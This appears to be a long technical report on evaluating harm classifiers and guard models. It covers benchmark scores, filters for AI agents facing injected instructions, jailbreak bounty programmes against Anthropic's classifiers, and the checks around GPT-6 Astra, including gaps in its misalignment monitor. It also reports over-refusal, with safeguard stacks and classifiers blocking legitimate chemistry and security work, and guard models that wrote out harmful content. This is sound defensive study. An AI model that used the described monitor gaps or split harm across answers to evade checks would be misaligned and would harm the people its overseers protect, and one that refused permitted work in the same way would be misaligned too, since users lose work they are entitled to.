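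The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one harmless answer in 10,500, for half of the flags to be correct. Public benchmarks are generally too small to confirm such a low rate. SafeRLHF's test set contains about 2,700 harmless answers, so even if a classifier flagged none of them, the test would only establish, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate is below about 0.11%. That rate would still allow more than 1,000 false alarms in a million answers. The operator can get a better estimate by running the classifier on a large sample of the service's own traffic.

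A classifier with high recall can still have gaps. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three toxicity classifiers that scored well in ordinary tests, then proved that each would give a harmless score to some points inside the region where it represents toxic text. They could not turn those points back into messages, so the proof shows that the classifiers can't be guaranteed to catch all toxic text, but not which messages they would miss.

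### Tests of requests and tests of answers

An output filter has to judge answers, but many published scores come from tests on requests. One such test is the 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, run in partnership with NVIDIA, which sells guard models and had several in the test. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. The comparison also included Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian, Google's ShieldGemma, gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's moderation service.

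Each model classified 7,232 requests: 5,083 from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot; 1,699 from WildGuardTest; and 450 from XSTest, where many harmless requests contain alarming words. The main score averages the F1 scores from the three datasets, so XSTest's 450 requests count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083. Artificial Analysis left the space for an answer empty, even though WildGuardTest includes labelled answers. The ranking therefore shows which models are good input guards but doesn't directly measure how well they would work as output filters.

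The average also depends on the share of harmful requests in each set. About 7% of ToxicChat is toxic, compared with 44% of XSTest. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. Artificial Analysis also reports recall and the false-positive rate separately, and an operator should look at both.

Scores on requests are a poor substitute for scores on answers because models often respond safely to malicious requests. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* found only weak agreement between labels on requests and labels on complete exchanges, mainly for this reason.

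In *GuardEval*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) scored requests and answers separately. They merged 13 existing datasets, kept nearly 6,700 examples for testing, and trained their own guard, GGuard, on the rest. The table shows macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless examples.

| Guard | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GGuard | 0.832 | 0.794 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.641 | 0.571 |
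| Llama Guard 3 | 0.614 | 0.556 |
| WildGuard | 0.278 | 0.314 |

Every guard except WildGuard did worse on answers. GGuard leads partly because its training data came from the same 13 sources as the test. On XSTest, which was not one of those sources, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.904 and GGuard 0.864.

WildGuard's score dropped from 0.889 on its own developers' test set to 0.278, which Machlovi and colleagues take as a sign that it generalises badly. Flipping a coin would score at least 0.33 on this measure, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless examples, so two scores below that level suggest a problem with the output format or the labels, as well as any weakness in the guard. The researchers kept the labels from the original datasets, and such labels can be unreliable. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators agreed with the original WildGuardMix labels on only 72.5% of requests.

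Tests that use only answers give closer results, and the winner depends on how the tester weights the datasets. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that gives only a label, with larger guards that write out their reasoning first. ResponseGuard had the best average on text answers, 79.71 out of 100. It led on SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, which supplied about two-thirds of those answers, but the reasoning guards were slightly ahead on the three smaller datasets. Weighting every dataset equally would therefore have helped the reasoning guards.

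Larger guards do not reliably catch more harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guards on 79,331 examples and found the highest recall, 83.97%, in a Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters. A 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard caught less. The paper treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missed harm is more dangerous than a false alarm. But recall alone can't rank guards, since a guard that flagged everything would score 100%.

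An operator choosing a guard for answers can start with the datasets that Choi and colleagues used to test ExpGuard. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF cover only answers. HarmBench, WildGuardTest, the second Aegis test set and ExpGuard's own test set have labels for both requests and answers.

### Specialised fields and other policies

A guard that does well on general harm may miss most violations in a specialised field. Kang, Chen and colleagues (*POLY-GUARD*, 2025) built a test from more than 150 real policies, including company codes of conduct, financial guidance and the European Union's AI Act. They extracted over 1,000 rules and had models with little safety training write examples that broke each one. They then had each example rewritten to comply with the rule but stay on the same subject, so a guard could not succeed by recognising the topic alone.

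They tested 19 guards. The table gives the recall of five of them in five areas.

| Guard | Finance | Law | Computer code | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| WildGuard | 77.1% | 63.8% | 50.3% | 86.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 65.8% | 29.0% | 75.9% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 49.0% | 49.2% | 7.5% | 69.8% | 38.7% |
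| Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

All five did best on cybersecurity, where the violations include malware and phishing. Insecure or biased code was much harder to recognise. A newer version is not always better. Llama Guard 4 caught more than Llama Guard 3 in four of these areas but almost nothing under the AI Act.

Azure's scores probably reflect its policy more than its accuracy, since a service built to find abusive content isn't designed to flag a plan for insider trading. POLY-GUARD consists of statements, requests and conversations, so an operator should repeat the test with model answers before relying on these figures for an output filter.

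Guards can also flag ordinary harm at similar rates but disagree about which answers are harmful. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that look up documents before answering, Llama Guard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard but below 0.5 for the other two pairs. An operator therefore has to check which answers each guard flags, not just how many, before replacing one with another.

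### Tool use

An AI agent can send emails, move money or edit files, so a filter in front of it has to judge actions as well as text. The danger often comes from an injected instruction, a command hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on a curated set of 60 tool calls, where it flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a public test for agents, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly blocked 10% of the users' own tasks.

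AgentDojo supplied only 35 injected instructions, so the 95% confidence interval for the 54% recall runs from about 38% to 70%. The test also left out the agent's earlier steps and the documents in which the instructions were hidden. A lower recall still makes sense, because Llama Guard's policy concerns harmful content, and an injected instruction to transfer money can look like an ordinary payment.

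In another experiment, Ray took 123 actions and presented each one twice with the same wording. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from an untrusted document. A judge that saw only the action could do no better than chance, whatever threshold it used. When judges were also given the source of the instruction, one with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in about 97% of pairs, while one with 3 billion did so in only about 56%, counting ties as half.

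Scores on fixed examples also can't show what an agent will do after the filter blocks it. Ray put a filter based on the 3-billion-parameter judge in front of a working agent for 949 test runs. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the filter blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a separate set of paired runs, five attacks succeeded only when the filter was on, because the blocked agent tried something else. Gemma 2 9B had an AUC of 0.81 on the fixed examples, but with the working agent it did not significantly reduce successful attacks at any threshold Ray tried.

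### New prompts and very different scores

A guard's training data may include public test questions or close variants of them. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research tasks. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

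Nearly all the new prompts are harmful, so a guard that approved everything would score only 7% on them, compared with about 38% on the public prompts. This difference in mix explains little of Qwen3Guard's fall, since the guard had correctly classified about nine in ten of both the harmful and the harmless public prompts. Young can't tell whether the guard had memorised the public prompts or the new style was harder to classify. In either case, a published score may not predict how well the guard will recognise requests that its developers haven't seen.

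Tests of Llama Guard 3 across the literature show that an operator can learn little from one score. The figures below come, in order, from Huang and colleagues, Young, Chen and colleagues, and Ray (two tests).

| Material | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 96% | 43% |
| Requests, mostly written to get past safeguards | 22% | 3% |
| Answers from five models | 13% to 36% | 0.6% to 7.4% |
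| Curated tool calls | 85% | 9% |
| Instructions for an agent | 54% | 10% |

Some of this variation comes from differences in the labels and in how the researchers prompted the guard, and the rest comes from real differences in the material. The operator needs a test that uses the product's own policy, real answers from its models, and the exact prompt and threshold the filter will use.

### Guards that answered harmful requests

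Two of the guards in Young's test sometimes complied with harmful requests instead of classifying them. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. They produced scripts for manipulating people, disinformation articles ready for publication and step-by-step instructions. Young used a program to find these cases by looking for long, conversational output, and checked only a sample by hand, so the percentages are approximate.

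This probably happens because developers make guards by retraining chat models, and some prompts bring back the original behaviour. Young's prompts may also have contributed, because they did not always match the format a guard was trained on. When he tried seven formats with Nemotron, between 13% and 21% of its output contained no recognisable verdict.

An operator can prevent most of the damage with ordinary software. The program around the guard should accept only the permitted labels, treat any other output as a block, and never show the guard's text to a user. It should also limit the output to the few tokens a label needs, unless the guard has to reason first. A benchmark should count missing verdicts separately, since dropping them would make the guard look more reliable than it is.

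### Recall on unanimous harmful answers

None of these scores shows whether a classifier catches the harmful answers that an agreement check would release. Finding out requires the independence test suggested earlier, which measures recall separately on harmful answers that every model gave and on those that at least one model did not give.

In an invented example, a test contains 1,000 harmful answers.

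| Harmful answers | Number | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 900 | 873 | 27 | 97% |
| Unanimous | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 57 | 94% |

Overall recall is 94%, but unanimous answers account for more than half of the misses even though they are only a tenth of the total. If the system also requires the models to agree, it withholds all the disputed answers anyway. The classifier then affects only the 100 unanimous answers, and 30 of those reach users.

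The test needs the same models that vote in the product, and it could run as follows:

1. Send the same dangerous requests to every model and keep all the answers.
2. Ask people who can't see the votes or the classifier's scores to label each answer under the policy.
3. Put a harmful answer in the unanimous group if every model gave essentially the same one, and in the disputed group otherwise.
4. Run the classifier at the threshold used in the product and calculate recall for each group.

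Sorting the harmless answers in the same way would show whether the classifier flags unusual ones more often.

No published study appears to have reported a harm classifier's recall by how many models gave a harmful answer. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* comes closest, because it counts how many of its seven models answered each request harmfully. Of the 509 requests that at least one model answered harmfully, 159 got a harmful answer from exactly one model and 18 from all seven.

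All seven models gave harmful answers to the same 18 requests, far more than chance would produce. Each model answered 5,992 requests, for a total of 41,944 answers, and the average harmful rate was 3.7%. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of requests on which all seven failed would be less than one-millionth. Models from one family overlapped even more. All three of Google's Gemma models, and no others, gave harmful answers to another 43 requests, so a panel of those three would have failed together on at least 61. These counts measure how often models failed on the same requests, not whether their answers matched.

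The classifier's recall on such answers could be higher or lower than average. A request that gets past seven models may look innocent enough to mislead the classifier too. But if the models complied with an openly dangerous request because their refusal training was weak, the classifier might easily recognise the answer.

The 18 requests on which all seven models failed produced 126 harmful answers, but seven answers to one request are too similar to count as seven separate tests. A recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points with 18 independent cases and about 9 with 100, which is small enough to distinguish 70% from 97%. At the rate in this study, finding 100 requests on which all seven models fail would mean testing about 33,000, or fewer than 10,000 if only the three Gemma models had to fail.

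## Attack tests and deployed systems

A benchmark tests every classifier on the same fixed examples, but a blocked attacker can change the request and try again. Red-teaming tests a safeguard against these repeated attempts, and live traffic shows how often it interrupts people who mean no harm. Anthropic has published both kinds of result for its two generations of Constitutional Classifiers.

### The first generation

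Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. About 183 of them actively participated. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. This estimate may be too high because they calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours.

The participants were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous requests in a field. They had to get answers to ten set questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An AI grader scored each answer against a list of key points, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the average score of a model that had not been trained to refuse. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

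None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. Many of the highest scores came from exploiting the grading rather than defeating the classifiers.

This prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. The test shows that a very strict filter can withstand a long attack, but few people would want to use a product that refuses so often.

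To find out how much the classifiers contributed, the researchers ran a 10% sample of the programme's prompts against different setups.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No training in refusal | about 16% |
| Training in refusal | about 14% |
| Training in refusal and an input classifier | 2% |
| Training in refusal and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unprotected model gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get past the safeguards. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the successful attacks that the input classifier had let through.

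Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test with 5,681 attack prompts of kinds left out of the training data, the attacks' success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to less than 5% with them. On 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

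The small rise in refusals was therefore measured on a different system from the one that people spent thousands of hours attacking. The practical version faced only automated attacks in this study.

An attacker who gets some answers may still fail to complete a dangerous project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this by assuming a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step process would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes the steps are independent, and an approach that works on one question may well work on the next.

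### The second generation

A year later, Cunningham and colleagues attacked the first-generation design again, with thresholds set so that it refused far less than the prototype had. They counted an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Testers found 13 such flaws. Four of these got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each one.

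The same paper reports tests of three newer designs. The table shows the number of flaws, the refusal rate on real traffic and the computation each system needs compared with the first generation.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
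| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system, with activation probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw. It took 30 hours to find and did not get the system to answer all eight questions. The counts are small, so chance could explain what looks like a large improvement. At the first generation's rate, attackers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, and about 12% of the time they would find one or none.

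A bounty programme can also miss what more determined attackers would find. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two external classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate on traffic with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but the first-generation system in their own table refused only 0.073%. The final system's rate is about a third lower than that, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% also includes any real attacks in the traffic, so the false-positive rate could be lower.

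The saving in computation is much clearer. If the first generation added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, a system that needs 3.5% as much computation as the first generation did adds about 0.8%.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Of two attacks on the first generation of classifiers, one cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and the other cut it to 49%. An attacker who can't check the science might then follow wrong instructions. But the gap between the two results suggests that other attacks could reduce accuracy less.

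Outsiders carried out many of these attacks, but all the published figures come from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, chose the questions and graded the answers.

### The checks around GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what OpenAI calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the launch, lists several checks around the model.

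| Check | What it looks for | What happens on a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Activation classifiers, for higher-risk uses | Signs that the model is about to write harmful content | The answer pauses while a separate check decides whether to block it |
| Topic classifiers | Biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | A reasoning model examines the content |
| Reasoning model | Breaches of the policy on those subjects | The system blocks high-risk answers |
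| Misalignment monitor | Actions the user did not authorise | The system can pause or end the conversation |
| Account review | Repeated or escalating attempts | OpenAI can restrict, suspend or ban the account |

The reasoning model resembles gpt-oss-safeguard and judges Astra's answer without comparing it with other models' answers. Its policy covers biological, chemical and cyber risks, so an operator who wants to stop dangerous diet advice needs another classifier, in addition to whatever Astra's own training prevents.

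OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the misalignment monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the model instead of holding back each action. On some versions of OpenAI's API, the monitor also can't connect separate requests into one conversation.

OpenAI reports that, with the production classifiers off, Astra refused 97.3% of a set of high-risk biological jailbreaks and 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 5.8% and 59.0%. These figures exaggerate the older model's weakness because attack programs had designed the prompts to get past GPT models.

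SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. But Astra also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1% for Sol.

Astra did better in OpenAI's own tests, responding safely to 99.8% of severe biological requests even without the monitors. OpenAI and SecureBio used different requests and scoring, and SecureBio's view of what a model should refuse may not match OpenAI's policy. SecureBio also notes that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in risk.

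SecureBio ran its capability tests with the classifiers turned off. Astra scored 57.8% on one of the tests of biological knowledge, the highest score SecureBio had seen on that test. The tests with classifiers on and off used different tasks, so they don't show how much harm the classifiers alone prevented.

Four private companies also tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which check had blocked an attempt, which ordinary users can't. According to OpenAI, none found a jailbreak that unlocked forbidden behaviour and left the model capable enough to carry it out. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company says it has since added protections against them. That search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies, which outside attackers would not normally have.

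### Claude's blocking classifiers and self-assessment

Anthropic assumes that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, but not new ones. It applies the same level of protection as it did for Opus 4.8, an earlier model.

Opus 5 also has cyber classifiers. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, describes an activation probe that checks all traffic and a trained classifier that checks suspicious conversations. The final system that Cunningham and colleagues tested has the same general arrangement.

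Anthropic has added a slower check to Claude models released since Fable 5, including Opus 5.5. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. Claude names the type of harm, assigns a priority for human review, records whether it refused and adds a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

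On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, or about 10,000 false alarms in a million conversations. That would be a serious problem if each flag blocked an answer, but according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, self-assessment only flags conversations for further investigation. Anthropic's real-time safeguards do the blocking.

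The 78% measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't show how much harm both miss. The check may also overlook harms that the model overlooks, but Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

### Seven safeguards around one model

All these systems have several layers so that one might catch what another misses. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

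Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure whether the seven safeguards in their stack fail independently. The stack protected Vicuna-7B, a small, older model, and included a guard classifier, a text filter and two activation probes. The researchers attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through.

To account for requests that the model answers easily, the researchers also repeated one attack with no safeguard in place. The results of separate runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

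The study therefore could not show that different-looking safeguards fail independently. It also found no pair that clearly shared a weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests. Pairs that included the guard classifier had correlations close to zero, but only because the guard blocked almost everything, leaving few failures to compare.

The guard alone cut the success rate of attacks from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. With all seven in place, 2.3% of attacks succeeded, which the researchers could not distinguish from the result for the guard alone. The guard was weaker against a second kind of attack, which succeeded 19% of the time.

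The model refused 8% of harmless requests with no safeguards, the guard by itself refused 26%, and the full stack refused 83%. The predicted rate for the full stack was 60%. The actual rate was higher because the stack refused 23 requests out of 100 that no single safeguard had refused. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, which can cause refusals that none of them would cause alone.

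The harmless requests were counterparts to the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer refusals. The result is still a reason for operators to remove any layer that blocks harmless requests without catching more harm.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

Critics often object that harm classifiers get in the way of people with good reasons for asking. The low refusal rates on Claude's traffic are evidence that this doesn't happen to most users, but a few could still be refused often. If chemistry questions made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one chemistry question in 20. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

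Security researchers have the same problem. Defenders write test exploits to check whether a flaw is real. On a set of tasks that involved writing one, Astra completed 2.4% in its standard configuration and 92% with Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including work that doesn't appear to involve cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but through the programming interface the task stops.

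Better classifiers can reduce the problem. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the trigger rate of Claude's safety classifiers on the FrontierBench benchmark fell from 42% to 5%, with little change in measured resistance to attack. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to have some blocks lifted.

Exemptions only help people who already have them when they need them, since an emergency is a bad time to apply. As thezvi understands the reports, Hugging Face had not obtained an exemption and tried to respond to its security incident with the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

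### The power of whoever writes the policy

The Daybreak results also show how much power a policy gives whoever writes it. The same model refuses or completes the same security task depending on whether OpenAI has approved the user. The company also treats accounts more strictly if it considers them high-risk, and says it is taking steps to restrict access in some countries.

Even a reasonable rule can favour one group over another. Anthropic now lets all Opus 5 users look for security flaws in source code, the form programmers write, but blocks the same work on compiled programs, the form companies usually distribute. NeuralTrust explains that searching source code is part of normal secure development, while searching compiled programs is more often a step towards an attack. But thezvi points out that this favours companies that release only compiled programs, since outsiders can't use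 Claude to look for flaws in them.

Replacing the classifier with an agreement check would not remove this power. Each model on the panel has learned its developer's rules about what to refuse, so the panel would apply several companies' policies at once, and the operator might not be able to read any of them. With a separate written policy, people can challenge specific rules.

Publishing the whole policy can create a security problem. Sharma and colleagues published their rules on chemical weapons but left out some details of the system, and OpenAI keeps parts of its safeguards report private because they could help attackers. Attack tests measure how well a classifier enforces a policy. They can't settle who should write the rules, because a classifier could accurately enforce an unfair policy.

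### Harm spread over many answers

Some harmful projects consist of steps that look harmless individually. A classifier that reads one answer at a time may correctly give each a low score, because no single answer breaks a rule. An agreement check has the same weakness, because every model on a panel may reasonably answer each question. OpenAI's analysis of cyber threats includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and tools.

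In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which the attackers divided the work among several AI agents. An operator who tested a filter one answer at a time would learn little about how it handles such a campaign. Business Standard reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests, and refusal rates in general, can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

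The main response is to look for patterns across conversations. OpenAI gives its monitors more context for high-risk users. In November, Anthropic opened a test version of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for signs of misuse across many requests and sends flagged cases to the customer's own security team.

This kind of monitoring requires keeping more of what people write. Under Anthropic's system, the customer stores the conversations and controls the encryption keys. Abdullahi reports that Anthropic receives information about each case but can't read the prompts and answers. This protects the customer's data, but Anthropic then depends on the customer to review the evidence and report back. An attacker who spreads the work over several companies' models would be even harder to detect, since each company would see only part of it.

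### The cost of a second model

A classifier adds computation to every answer, and the first generation added a substantial amount. Operators who can read the model's activations can avoid most of this overhead, as the second generation did. An operator without that access could use two external classifiers in sequence, which need 27.8% as much computation as the first generation. Based on Sharma and colleagues' estimate of the first generation's overhead, this would add about 7% to the computation needed to run the model.

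Some checks take more computation. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use for unauthorised actions takes a significant amount. People also have to review flagged accounts and handle appeals, and the computation figures don't include that work.

A harm classifier is cheap compared with an agreement check. Asking three similarly priced models the same question costs about three times as much as asking one. If the operator runs a classifier only on the answer it plans to release, even the first-generation classifier's 23.7% overhead would add about 8% to the cost of asking all three models.
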